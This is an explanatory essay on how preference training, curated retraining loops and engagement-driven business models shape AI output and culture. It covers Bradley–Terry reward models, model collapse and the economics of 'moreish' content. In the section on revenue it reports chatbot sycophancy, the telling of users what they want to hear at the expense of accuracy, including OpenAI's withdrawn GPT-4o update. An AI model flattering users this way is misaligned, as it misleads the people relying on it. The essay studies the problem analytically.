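# How User Preferences and Platform Incentives Shape AI-Mediated Culture

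## How AI systems learn from users, and what culture means here

AI-mediated culture is the language, taste, ideas and creative work that people receive through artificial intelligence or make with its help. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI draft letters and answer questions, image generators make pictures from text, and recommender systems rank the posts, songs and products that users see. The firms that run these systems record what users choose and use some of those records to build later versions. Users' choices and the firms' need for revenue both influence what the systems produce, and therefore what many people read, imitate and pass on.

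In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of how far people's preferences and platforms' commercial interests determine how machines come to behave and the culture that passes through them. Their article is a research agenda and offers no new data on this question. They propose network models of how ideas spread under different recommender objectives, and simulations in which generative models supply the novelties. They also propose A/B tests (randomised comparisons of an old and a new version) that set diversity against engagement, meaning measured use such as messages sent or days active. Finally, they propose studying training on human feedback as "cultural selection on AI".

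### The feedback loop

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe the core of the process. Users' choices produce the data from which a recommender learns, the recommender influences what users choose next, and those choices feed the next round of training. For a commercial chatbot the circuit is longer:

1. Users express preferences. They pick one of two answers, press a thumbs-up, carry on talking or come back the next day. Any such record is a preference signal.
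2. The firm turns some of these signals into training. It also chooses which candidate model to release, and business measures such as retention (the share of users who return after a given number of days) enter into that choice.
3. The released model's outputs reach people.
4. Some of those people change how they write, what they like or how they work.
5. The changed text ends up in the data for later models, and the changed tastes show up in new preference signals.

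Pedreschi and colleagues grant that librarians and friends made recommendations long before computers did. They think AI has magnified features of the process, including traceability and speed, because a platform keeps a record of what it suggested and what the user then did, and can retrain on that record with little human oversight. The reach is also large. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's own researchers, reports that in a single test comparing three versions of one Meta assistant on live users, each version answered at least a million prompts.

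None of this guarantees a feedback loop between AI systems and their users, so each step needs separate evidence. A firm may collect thumbs-up ratings but use them only to compare versions. People may read a chatbot's prose all day without changing how they write.

### From a comparison to a score

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" by naming George W. Bush, then goes on to mention senators, executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives only Bush's name and dates in office.

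In that further training, engineers show the model examples of questions with good answers, reward correct solutions to mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the result, and adjust the model towards answers that people favour, which is called preference training. Preference training is the stage at which people's tastes influence the model, and in Lambert's account it works largely on style, such as tone, warmth and format.

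Learning from users usually begins with two answers to the same prompt. A person marks which is better, often on a scale from "A by far" to "B by far", and engineers commonly reduce the mark to a win or a loss. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because the person only judged it better than the other one.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict such verdicts. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each prompt and answer. The formula that connects these numbers to choices comes from Bradley and Terry's statistical model of 1952. Give each answer a positive strength p. Then

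P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose answer A has strength 3 and answer B has strength 1. The formula predicts that A wins 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons. Reward models output the logarithm of the strength, r = ln p, because a logarithm can take any value, and the same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With r(A) ≈ 1.10 and r(B) = 0, the result is again 75%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.10 and 10 would give the same result. A score on its own therefore does not measure an amount of quality.

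Engineers train the reward model with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty in the example is −ln 0.75, about 0.29. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.25, about 1.39, and the correction is larger. Over many pairs, the scores settle where the average penalty is lowest.

The 75% could arise in two ways, and the difference matters for culture. Every judge might waver and pick A three times in four, or three-quarters of the judges might always want A while the rest always want B. The formula treats the two cases alike. Lambert makes the related point that low agreement among the people who label the data may hide differences in their situations, which the reward model then averages over. A single score can also represent only transitive preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*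 (2026), a paper on game-theoretic alternatives, explains. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can represent those preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy whose scores the data do not determine for kinds of text that the comparisons did not cover.

In the last step the chat model itself changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this pressure would push the chat model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The training maximises

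average score − β × drift from the reference model,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how much it counts. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Take the same two answers and suppose that the reference copy gives them equally often. With β = 1 the trained model gives A three times as often as B, which matches the judges. With β = 0.25 it gives A 81 times as often. A three-to-one taste among judges has turned into near-unanimity in the output, although no judge has changed their mind.

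Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to do this, trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so the same limits apply.

### Whose preferences enter

The best-known chatbots may learn only partly from their users. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers give these paid annotators long instructions that set priorities and cover difficult cases. The data arrive in weekly batches, and a smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. Developers also use other AI models as judges, and outsiders do not know the current balance between human and AI judgments.

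Users' explicit ratings are another source. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they preferred, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that such companies train on the user's selections. This is one of the most direct ways consumer taste shapes the next model.

A third kind of record comes from users' behaviour, such as whether they continue the conversation, repeat the question, close the tab or return the next day. These records are plentiful because users don't have to give feedback deliberately, but they are harder to interpret. A person may repeat a question because the answer was fascinating or because it was useless.

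The Meta paper shows how one firm chose among these options. Han, Chen and colleagues argue that expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, and they wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They chose heart reactions after comparing three reactions that users could leave on their first day with Meta AI and checking who was still active between days 8 and 14. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

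Those figures are correlations, so a model that earns more hearts won't necessarily keep more users. The analysis controlled for how many prompts a person sent on the first day, among other things, but people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back.

Hearts are also a narrow signal. Users gave them to roughly one message in a thousand. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often left them as a friendly way to end a chat. A reward model trained on a million examples with and without hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to them. Its developers warn that, used alone, the model would give too much weight to a signal that mainly reflects positive tone.

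They nevertheless recommend it as one check before releasing a new version. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. A firm can thus estimate how users will react to a new version before any of them see it. Retention was much harder to predict from individual answers. The firm therefore trains for retention through a quicker proxy, and the choice of proxy determines which habits of speech the training rewards.

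### Revenue, and choices people would stand by

Firms earn money from these systems in three main ways, which a single firm can combine. The first is subscriptions. Users pay a fixed monthly fee, so the firm gains when they renew, but a very heavy user can cost more in computing power than the fee brings in. The second is usage-based pricing, where customers pay for the amount of text or the number of images the model processes, so revenue rises with volume. Most of these customers are businesses and programmers who build the model into their own products. The third is advertising. The service is free to users and advertisers pay for views or clicks, so the firm earns more when it has more users and they spend more time on the service.

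*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how intelligent machines affect cultural evolution, says that business models often gear algorithms "towards maximizing user engagement for profit". The claim refers to recommender systems. Whether it also holds for a chatbot funded by subscriptions depends on what heavy use costs the provider and what makes people renew.

Engagement can be a harmful target because people don't always choose what they would endorse on reflection. They often do, and Brinkmann and colleagues call engagement a signal of value to users as well as to platforms. A person who returns to a chatbot every day may simply find it useful. But someone who asks for comments on a draft may pick the answer that praises it and later wish they had picked the one that found the mistakes. Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or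 their interests is called sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it.

Lambert gives further reasons to be cautious about inferring preferences from choices. How an interface displays options influences what people pick. Preferences also drift, possibly even while one annotator works through a long series of examples, but the mathematics is based on the assumption that each judgment is independent of the last. A click records what somebody chose under particular conditions. To learn what they would stand by, a researcher has to ask again later or observe what they do when the conditions change. Brinkmann and colleagues want research to establish when maximising engagement makes users better off and when it makes them worse off.

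### What counts as culture

Scholars have never agreed on what "culture" means. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, note that some take it to be the sum of human experience, while others think it is impossible to measure. Brinkmann and colleagues give a narrower definition, which is more useful for tracing the effects of AI. They define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that people acquire from others through social transmission. This includes words, styles, ideas and practices.

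On this view, culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that traits differ within a population. Generative AI can add to it, as when DALL·E, an early image model from OpenAI, combined an armchair with an avocado. Transmission is the passing of traits between people through observation or teaching, and chatbots are now part of it when students learn from them. Selection occurs when some traits become more common than others because more people adopt them.

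The survey's clearest case of machine output entering human culture is the game of Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that professionals found bizarre. The quality of professional play, as rated by a strong Go program, had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied AlphaGo's moves and also developed new ones that differed from both AlphaGo's and earlier human play. AlphaGo first learned to reproduce human games from a large database, then improved by playing against itself, where moves were judged by whether they helped it win rather than whether users liked them. The case is therefore evidence that machine output can change human practice, but not evidence about the role of preference signals or revenue.

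Recommenders filter what people see, and people in turn select among machines. Brinkmann and colleagues compare preference training to a class in which the machine, as student, offers a range of solutions and human teachers pick the best. Han, Leibo and colleagues add that people also shape machine behaviour through the market, by choosing one language model over another. The favoured models then talk to large numbers of people, so this selection also affects human culture. Both groups of researchers warn of "model collapse", the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on machine output.

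The evolutionary comparison fits the mechanics of training quite well. A chat model produces varied answers, people or their proxies choose among them, and training retains what they chose. The comparison fits the firm's role less well. The firm decides how much users' preferences count, which looks more like a breeder choosing which traits to select for than like a population left to itself. In Han, Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the engineers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then set the weight on predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

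Language models can also become agreeable without preference training. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that models acquired a tendency to repeat users' stated views through training on human text alone. A chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't prove that user ratings or the pursuit of revenue caused it.

Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that cultural traits depend on one another for their meaning, which a definition in terms of separate traits leaves out. Ripped jeans, for example, have signalled poverty, punk rebellion and fashion. A study that counts how often a word occurs can likewise miss a change in meaning, or appear to show one where the meaning has stayed the same. Measuring culture with AI models raises another difficulty, because the models now also write part of the culture. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore describe AI as both a mirror and an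 engine of culture. Counting words and comparing styles is still the most practical way to begin, but the counts need interpretation.

### Which evidence can test which link

Pedreschi and colleagues sort research on recommenders by whether it uses real platforms or simulations, and by whether it compares randomised or otherwise controlled groups or observes without intervening. Both distinctions also apply to research on chatbots. Controlled comparisons give the strongest evidence of cause. In one experiment on Twitter, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order and others saw a personalised feed. Personalisation amplified political messages, and it benefited mainstream right-wing parties more than mainstream left-wing ones. Such experiments usually need the platform's cooperation. Observational studies can cover more people over longer periods, but it is hard to separate the system's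 influence from what users wanted anyway. A study of YouTube found that recommendations can add to political polarisation, mainly through the user's own preferences.

Simulations can run the whole feedback loop many times. In one that Pedreschi and colleagues discuss, police go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, their reports feed the next prediction, and the simulated map of crime drifts away from the historical record. The simulation shows that such a loop can distort its own predictions, but not how often this happens in practice.

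| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and economic models | Whether stated assumptions are enough to produce an outcome over many rounds | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Training experiments | Whether a given preference signal changes a model's behaviour | Whether firms train on that signal |
| Tests on live users | Whether a new version changes what users do during the test | Lasting changes in taste or language |
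| Company documents | How a firm chose its signals and why it released a version | Whatever the firm left out |
| Market observation | Which products people adopt and how firms earn money | Why people adopt them, and with what effect |
| Experiments on people | Whether AI output changes a person's words, views or work | Size and duration outside the experiment |
| Measurements of language and creative work | Whether usage or style shifted after AI systems spread | The cause, and any role of user preferences |

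No row in the table covers the full feedback loop with real users. To study it, Pedreschi and colleagues call for data that record, at every round, what the system offered, how users responded and how the firm retrained the system on those responses. Existing datasets typically include users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. The companies own most of the data and rarely publish them.

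## Mathematical models of training on what users choose

If the images Midjourney users pick later enter a training set, the next model learns from output that people have already filtered. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that over many rounds of this process, the average reward, a score representing users' preferences, rises towards its maximum while variety shrinks.

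In each round of their model, the current generator produces K candidates and a user picks one, following the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to K. The picked outputs are the curated data, and the next generator learns to reproduce them without using a reward model or the rejected candidates.

If r is the reward of an output, the result for one round is

next average of e^r ≥ current average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) × (current variance of e^r) / (largest possible e^r).

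The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs please users more than others. In the limit, the generator makes only the top-scoring outputs, so the only variety left is among outputs that tie for the top score. Those outputs keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the first generator.

When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r and rescales. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), the same as in preference training with a penalty weight β of 1/t. If the two answers with strengths 3 and 1 again start out equally common, four rounds of curation make the first 81 times as common as the second, as does preference training with β = 0.25. A developer who collects pictures that people liked enough to post is therefore doing a kind of preference training, perhaps unintentionally.

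### Two styles, with and without outside data

A small example shows how fast this works. A model writes in style A half the time and in style B the other half. Users see two answers and pick A in 60% of the pairs that contain one of each. If A's share is p, both answers are in style A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share in the next model is

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

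Starting from 50%, the first three rounds give:

- 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55
- 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.5995
- 0.5995 + 0.2 × 0.5995 × 0.4005 ≈ 0.6475

Even with this fairly mild preference, the share reaches 89% after ten rounds and tends to 100%, because the added term stays positive as long as any B remains.

Now suppose that half of each training set is reference data, meaning data from outside the loop such as human writing, and that it contains the two styles equally. The next share becomes

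0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p)) = 0.25 + 0.6p − 0.1p².

The share stops changing when this equals p, which gives p² + 4p − 2.5 = 0 and p = √6.5 − 2, or about 55%. Over three rounds, a starting share of 50% rises to 52.5%, 53.7% and 54.4%, while a starting share of 90% falls to 70.9%, 62.5% and 58.6%. The gap between any two starting points shrinks by at least 40% each round, so they all converge to the same share. Concentration increases with less reference data. The share settles near 64% with 25% reference data and near 79% with 10%.

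For the general case, Ferbach and colleagues proved that a loop with reference data still ends up with a higher average reward than the reference data. They also proved a limit on how far its output can stray from those data when the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. This threshold is one-half for two outputs and three-quarters for four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) found in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that above the same threshold the loop has a single resting point and reaches it from any start. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since the two-style example sits exactly on it and still converges.

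Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. An image classifier stood in for the user. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. This reward was not meant to favor any class, but the class shares grew increasingly unequal because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the class shares stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose.

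The second test is more worrying for culture, because users who prefer pictures they can recognise at a glance could narrow the range of subjects even if they don't dislike any subject.

### Model collapse

Variety can also disappear when nobody chooses among outputs. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues observed that when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones, the rare parts of the original data vanish, which is the best-known form of model collapse. Chance alone can cause this. If a motif appears on average once in 1,000 outputs, a training set of 1,000 outputs will lack it about 37% of the time, and the next model will have no example to learn from.

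Sampling and learning errors cause this kind of collapse, and they tend to make the output worse. Curation makes the output less varied even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Users' average reward rises as this happens, so a firm that tracks only ratings would see an improvement.

Outside data help against both. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) reviews the remedies for model collapse. Bertrand and colleagues showed that retraining stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and enough of each generation's data is real. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by adding synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing them. Dohmatob and colleagues found that real examples of rare material restore performance only if they cover what was lost.

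### When tastes change as well

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes stay the same however much AI output they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, citing experiments in which AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions. Its model has three rules.

The first describes choice. Each output x has a list of features, φ(x), which could record its tone or subject. Users' tastes at round t form a matching list of weights, w. The reward of an output is the product w · φ(x), which lies between −1 and 1, and users pick candidate x from K candidates with probability

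e^(τ w·φ(x)) / (the sum of the same expression over all K candidates).

The number τ sets how strongly differences in reward affect users' choices. In one of the paper's illustrations, users prefer casual prose, so a casual text has a reward of about 0.99 and a poetic one 0.04. Users would choose the casual text 72% of the time with τ = 1 and 99% of the time with τ = 5.

The second rule describes retraining:

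p_next(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x).

Here p(x) is the current share of output x, p_ref(x) is its share in the reference data, and η is the fraction of the training set that is curated. H(x) is the factor by which users' choices multiply the share of x. In the first round of the two-style example, H is 1.1 for style A because its share rose from 50% to 55%.

The third rule describes preference drift, the change in taste that exposure causes:

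w_next = (1 − b) × w + b × (average features of the new model's output).

If b is 0.01, users' tastes move 1% of the way towards the model's typical output each round, and if b is 1, they move all the way.

When the model trains only on curated data (η = 1), a mixture of outputs can last only if users like everything in it equally. Each output also has a steady state in which the model produces nothing else and users' tastes match it exactly. The state the system reaches depends on where it starts. Wei and colleagues prove that if one output begins with a large enough share, and users' tastes begin close enough to its features, its share tends to 100% and tastes converge to match it.

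When features are never negative, as in the paper's experiments, "large enough" means the output must start with more than 87.5% of production for the proof to apply. The proof therefore shows that a near-monopoly sustains itself, but it doesn't establish which output comes to dominate when shares start out even.

When tastes drift, the style that users initially prefer can lose because they see more of the other one. With fixed tastes, the preferred style wins however rare it is at the start. Suppose that style A starts at 10%, that users initially pick it in 60% of mixed pairs, and that τ = 1 and b = 0.5. The reward gap in favour of A is then ln 1.5, about 0.405. After one round, A's share has risen to 11.8%, so A's share of the new output minus the other style's is 0.118 − 0.882 = −0.764. Tastes move halfway towards this value, which changes the reward gap to 0.5 × 0.405 + 0.5 × (−0.764)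 ≈ −0.18. Users now pick A in only about 46% of mixed pairs, and from then on its share falls towards zero.

Enough reference data change the result. Wei and colleagues prove that the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from every start, if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how strongly a change in the current output can affect the next model, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in taste. Since every start leads to the same equilibrium, users' original tastes leave no trace in it. In the two-style example with half reference data, τ = 1 and drifting tastes, the share of A settles at 50% instead of 55%. Users come to like what they are shown, and their initial lean towards A fades. Whoever chooses the reference data then has more say over the long-run culture than the users who do the picking. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the risk and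 warn that someone could use the same method to filter out particular content.

### What the experiments add

Wei and colleagues tested their model on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained image generator. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, and a simulated user kept 5,000 of them for retraining. When the user initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. Cats came to dominate the output when the user initially preferred them instead. When 90% of the images in each training set were real, the output stayed close to an equal mix of classes in both cases. When 50% were real, planes settled at around half of the output.

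A second type of image generator shifted toward planes more slowly. Planes made up 58% to 59% of its pictures after ten rounds in three separate runs, and the pictures grew blurry. For text, the researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news items in four categories. More than 90% of items were about sport by the tenth round when they used only curated data and a simulated preference for sport. But GPT-2 learned imperfectly, producing an uneven mix of categories even when it trained only on an equal one.

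These runs support the prediction about concentration better than the one about taste. The simulated user preferred only planes from the start, and with b = 0.01 its tastes hardly moved in 20 rounds. With faster drift (b = 0.3), tastes first spread out towards the mixed output, which slowed the output's shift to planes. The shift also depended on setting τ = 5, because with τ = 1 the classes stayed close to balanced.

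The proof about reference data doesn't cover the experiments either. At τ = 5, it applies only if fewer than about one example in ten billion is curated, but the stable runs used one curated example in ten. Wei and colleagues describe their bounds as worst-case values. The runs suggest that far less reference data than the proof requires can keep the mix stable, at least for ten kinds of picture over 20 rounds.

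The researchers also asked how to choose reference data cheaply. They set a minimum share of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and assumed that pictures of these cost more to collect. An equal mix of real images, making up half the training set, cost 41,000 units and left all four classes below the minimum. A mix almost entirely of these four classes cost 44,043 units and kept them all above the minimum, while making up only a third of the training set. The same method fell slightly short for text, where GPT-2 reached 14% world news against a target of 15%. Deliberately collecting what the loop would otherwise lose may work better than adding human work at random, but somebody has to decide what to protect.

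### Accepting the default

In the models so far, variety shrinks because people choose the outputs they like best. Castro and colleagues show that it can shrink even if nobody rates or compares outputs, because telling an AI exactly what you want takes effort.

In this model, each user has a preferred version of some piece of work, such as an abstract or a passage of code. The AI starts with the distribution of preferences across the population, and each user decides how much to tell it about their own. The AI then updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, and returns its best guess at the preferred version. Users minimise the sum of the effort of explaining and the remaining mismatch between the output and what they wanted, or do the work themselves, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

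Suppose three users each need a letter that would take 30 minutes to write unaided. The first finds the default draft slightly off and would spend up to 5 minutes to fix it, but explaining her style would take 10, so she accepts the draft. The second dislikes the default as much as losing 40 minutes. He spends 10 minutes explaining his style and gets a draft whose remaining faults bother him as much as losing another 8 minutes, for a total of 18. The third has such unusual tastes that explaining them would take 35 minutes, so she writes the letter herself.

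On average, what users produce with AI is closer to the population's mean preference than their own preferences are. Users whose preferences are neither the most typical nor the most unusual end up with work furthest from what they wanted.

If the AI then learns what people want from the resulting work, its default moves further towards the average and unusual tastes take more effort to express. People's work becomes less varied, in what Castro and colleagues call a homogenisation "death spiral". Unlike ordinary model collapse, this happens even if the AI learns perfectly.

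How much variety is lost depends on the users with the most unusual preferences. If everyone must use the AI and preferences have a limit in both directions, all output becomes identical after a finite number of rounds. If preferences have no limit, output never becomes identical in finite time, although variety may still fade in the long run. With enough extreme preferences, variety persists. Filtering rare views out of the training data therefore removes material that could have preserved variety.

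The result changes when users can work without AI. As the AI's default output grows blander, the users with the most unusual tastes stop using it, and their unaided work enters the next training set and makes the AI more varied again. Variety then provably stays above some minimum, and in simulations it rises and falls in cycles. By this reasoning, the risk is greatest where working without AI is hard, as with image generation for people who cannot draw. Tools that make tastes easier to express, such as saved instructions, also counter the loss of variety.

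These results describe rational users in an abstract model. They explain how convenience could make users' work more alike, but they do not measure how often people accept a default they dislike.

### Variety as the raw material of progress

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* that less variety can slow later improvement, which would make it harder to justify in exchange for better work. They build on anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 model of cumulative culture, the process by which each generation improves on what it learned from the last.

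In that model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies them. Progress therefore depends on the average copying error and on the spread of results. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both, a little for people who use it as a complement (asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves) and a lot for people who use it as a substitute (letting it produce most of the work).

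The mechanism is easy to calculate. Results follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for the best of several attempts, and the best of 1,000 learners lands on average about 7.5 units of spread above the most likely result. The average learner lands about 0.6 units of spread above the most likely result. Suppose that without AI the most likely result falls 5 short of the person copied and the spread is 1. One pair of settings in the paper has complementary use cutting the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, and substitution cutting both by half. Skill relative to the person copied is then:

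| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 below | 2.5 above |
| Complement | 3.5 below | 3.1 above |
| Substitute | 2.2 below | 1.2 above |

Substitution is best for the average person in any one generation, but it advances the frontier most slowly. In the researchers' simulations, it took 18 generations for populations that adopted complementary use to overtake those that adopted substitution. The ranking depends on the assumed numbers. If complementary use cut the spread by 40%, as another of their simulations assumes, the best learner in this example would land only 0.5 above, worse than with no AI.

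People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI, and they are more likely to copy someone more skilled. Substitution then becomes the dominant use, because its users do better on average at any given moment. Zhong and colleagues propose selection between groups as a safeguard. If people learn mostly within their own group, a group that uses AI as a complement has time to build its long-run advantage before substitution spreads into it, and other groups then copy it. In one simulation with 1,000 people in three groups, this worked when 85% of encounters were within the group. In a broader set of runs with other settings, it required more than 90%.

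Zhong and colleagues conclude that society should preserve boundaries between organisations and train many specialised models on varied data. This recommendation goes well beyond what the simulations can support. They say that the model, including the part they took from Henrich, lacks strong empirical validation. They also did not model the possibility that AI lets people go through generations of learning faster, which could make up for smaller steps.

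### How far the assumptions hold

The curated-data models assume that all users have the same tastes. Firms come close to this in training, since a single reward model averages the judgments of everyone it learned from. But users differ, and the outcome depends on how they differ. Zhao and colleagues let users vary at random around one shared reward and found that the training loop still converges. With curated data alone, however, the loop is unstable. If users choosing between styles A and B pick A 50.1% of the time, the model eventually produces only A, but if they pick A 49.9% of the time, it eventually produces only B.

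Lasting disagreement between users is harder on minorities than wavering by individual users. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the two the same way, so in the two-style example B disappears even if 40% of users want only B. Wei and colleagues leave groups whose tastes change separately to future work. These models also omit that, in practice, users in the minority can ask for the style they want, as long as the AI can still produce it.

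Some users may also choose dishonestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. The loop still benefits genuine users if the hostile picks correlate positively with genuine taste, but this is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative. In the two-style example, hostile users who always pick B reverse the outcome once they exceed one-sixth of all users, because at one-sixth A's share of picks falls to (1 − 1/6) × 60% = 50%. When 20% of users are hostile, A dies out if the model trains only on curated data. If half the training data are reference data, A's share settles near 49%, so reference data limit the damage but do not restore what genuine users want.

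Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhang, Wei and Zhang, *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, on models that train on one another's output. In that setting, even users' honest choices can have a weaker effect than intended, or the opposite effect.

The models also assume that no new human work enters the training data unless someone adds it. In practice, people keep writing and drawing, and Ferbach and colleagues expect future web data to remain a mixture of human and machine work. Firms also pay people to write and judge answers. But human work protects variety only to the extent that it stays different from the models' output, and it may move towards their style, whereas the equations treat reference data as fixed. If the human half of the training set in the two-style example always copied the previous model's mix, A's share would go from p to p + 0.1p(1 − p) with each new model,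 and would still tend to 100%, at half the speed.

The third assumption, that models are fully retrained on selected outputs, has the least support. Selected outputs do enter some datasets. JourneyDB, a research collection, contains Midjourney images that users had asked to enlarge. LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images, includes synthetic pictures that passed a filter trained on human ratings. Those ratings came from a group that, according to its own documentation, lacked diversity. Lambert also reports that image companies train on users' selections. But none of these papers documents a firm that trains a new model on selected outputs alone.

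Chatbot developers are further from that extreme, because preference training is only one stage of their process and includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy. The penalty preserves variety over many product generations only if earlier rounds of preference training have not shaped the reference copy. If each new version uses its predecessor as the reference, the reference shifts with every version, and the effects multiply as they do in Ferbach and colleagues' equation. Judging how close a commercial model comes to these results would require knowing how much of its training data consists of users' picks and how often the firm replaces the reference copy, but firms do not routinely publish either figure.

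## Economic models of engagement and revenue

The models of curated data treat whatever users pick as what they want. If so, a firm that maximises engagement serves its users, because people use a product more when it does more for them. Economists and computer scientists have studied two ways in which engagement can overstate how much users benefit. Users may stay longer than they would like, and creators may fill a service with material that attracts attention but offers little value. Whether a firm profits from this extra engagement depends largely on how it charges.

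### When longer use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may empty the bowl while hoping that someone will take it away, so a host who refills it has misread what the guest wants. The firm in the paper's model likewise wants to make users happy but sees only how long they stay, so the problem arises even without a profit motive. The paper cites experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

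Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they count the reflective self's benefit as the user's real benefit. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to continue only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly foresees how much time the impulsive self will waste.

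Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. This gives

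average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With the invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, more moreish content has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
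| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If a firm makes its content steadily more moreish, engagement triples and then vanishes as users quit "cold turkey". Engagement peaks exactly where users gain nothing. The firm could also have reached three items per session by making content that stays interesting for longer (p = 0 and q = 2/3), and the benefit would then be 6 instead of 3. The firm can't tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

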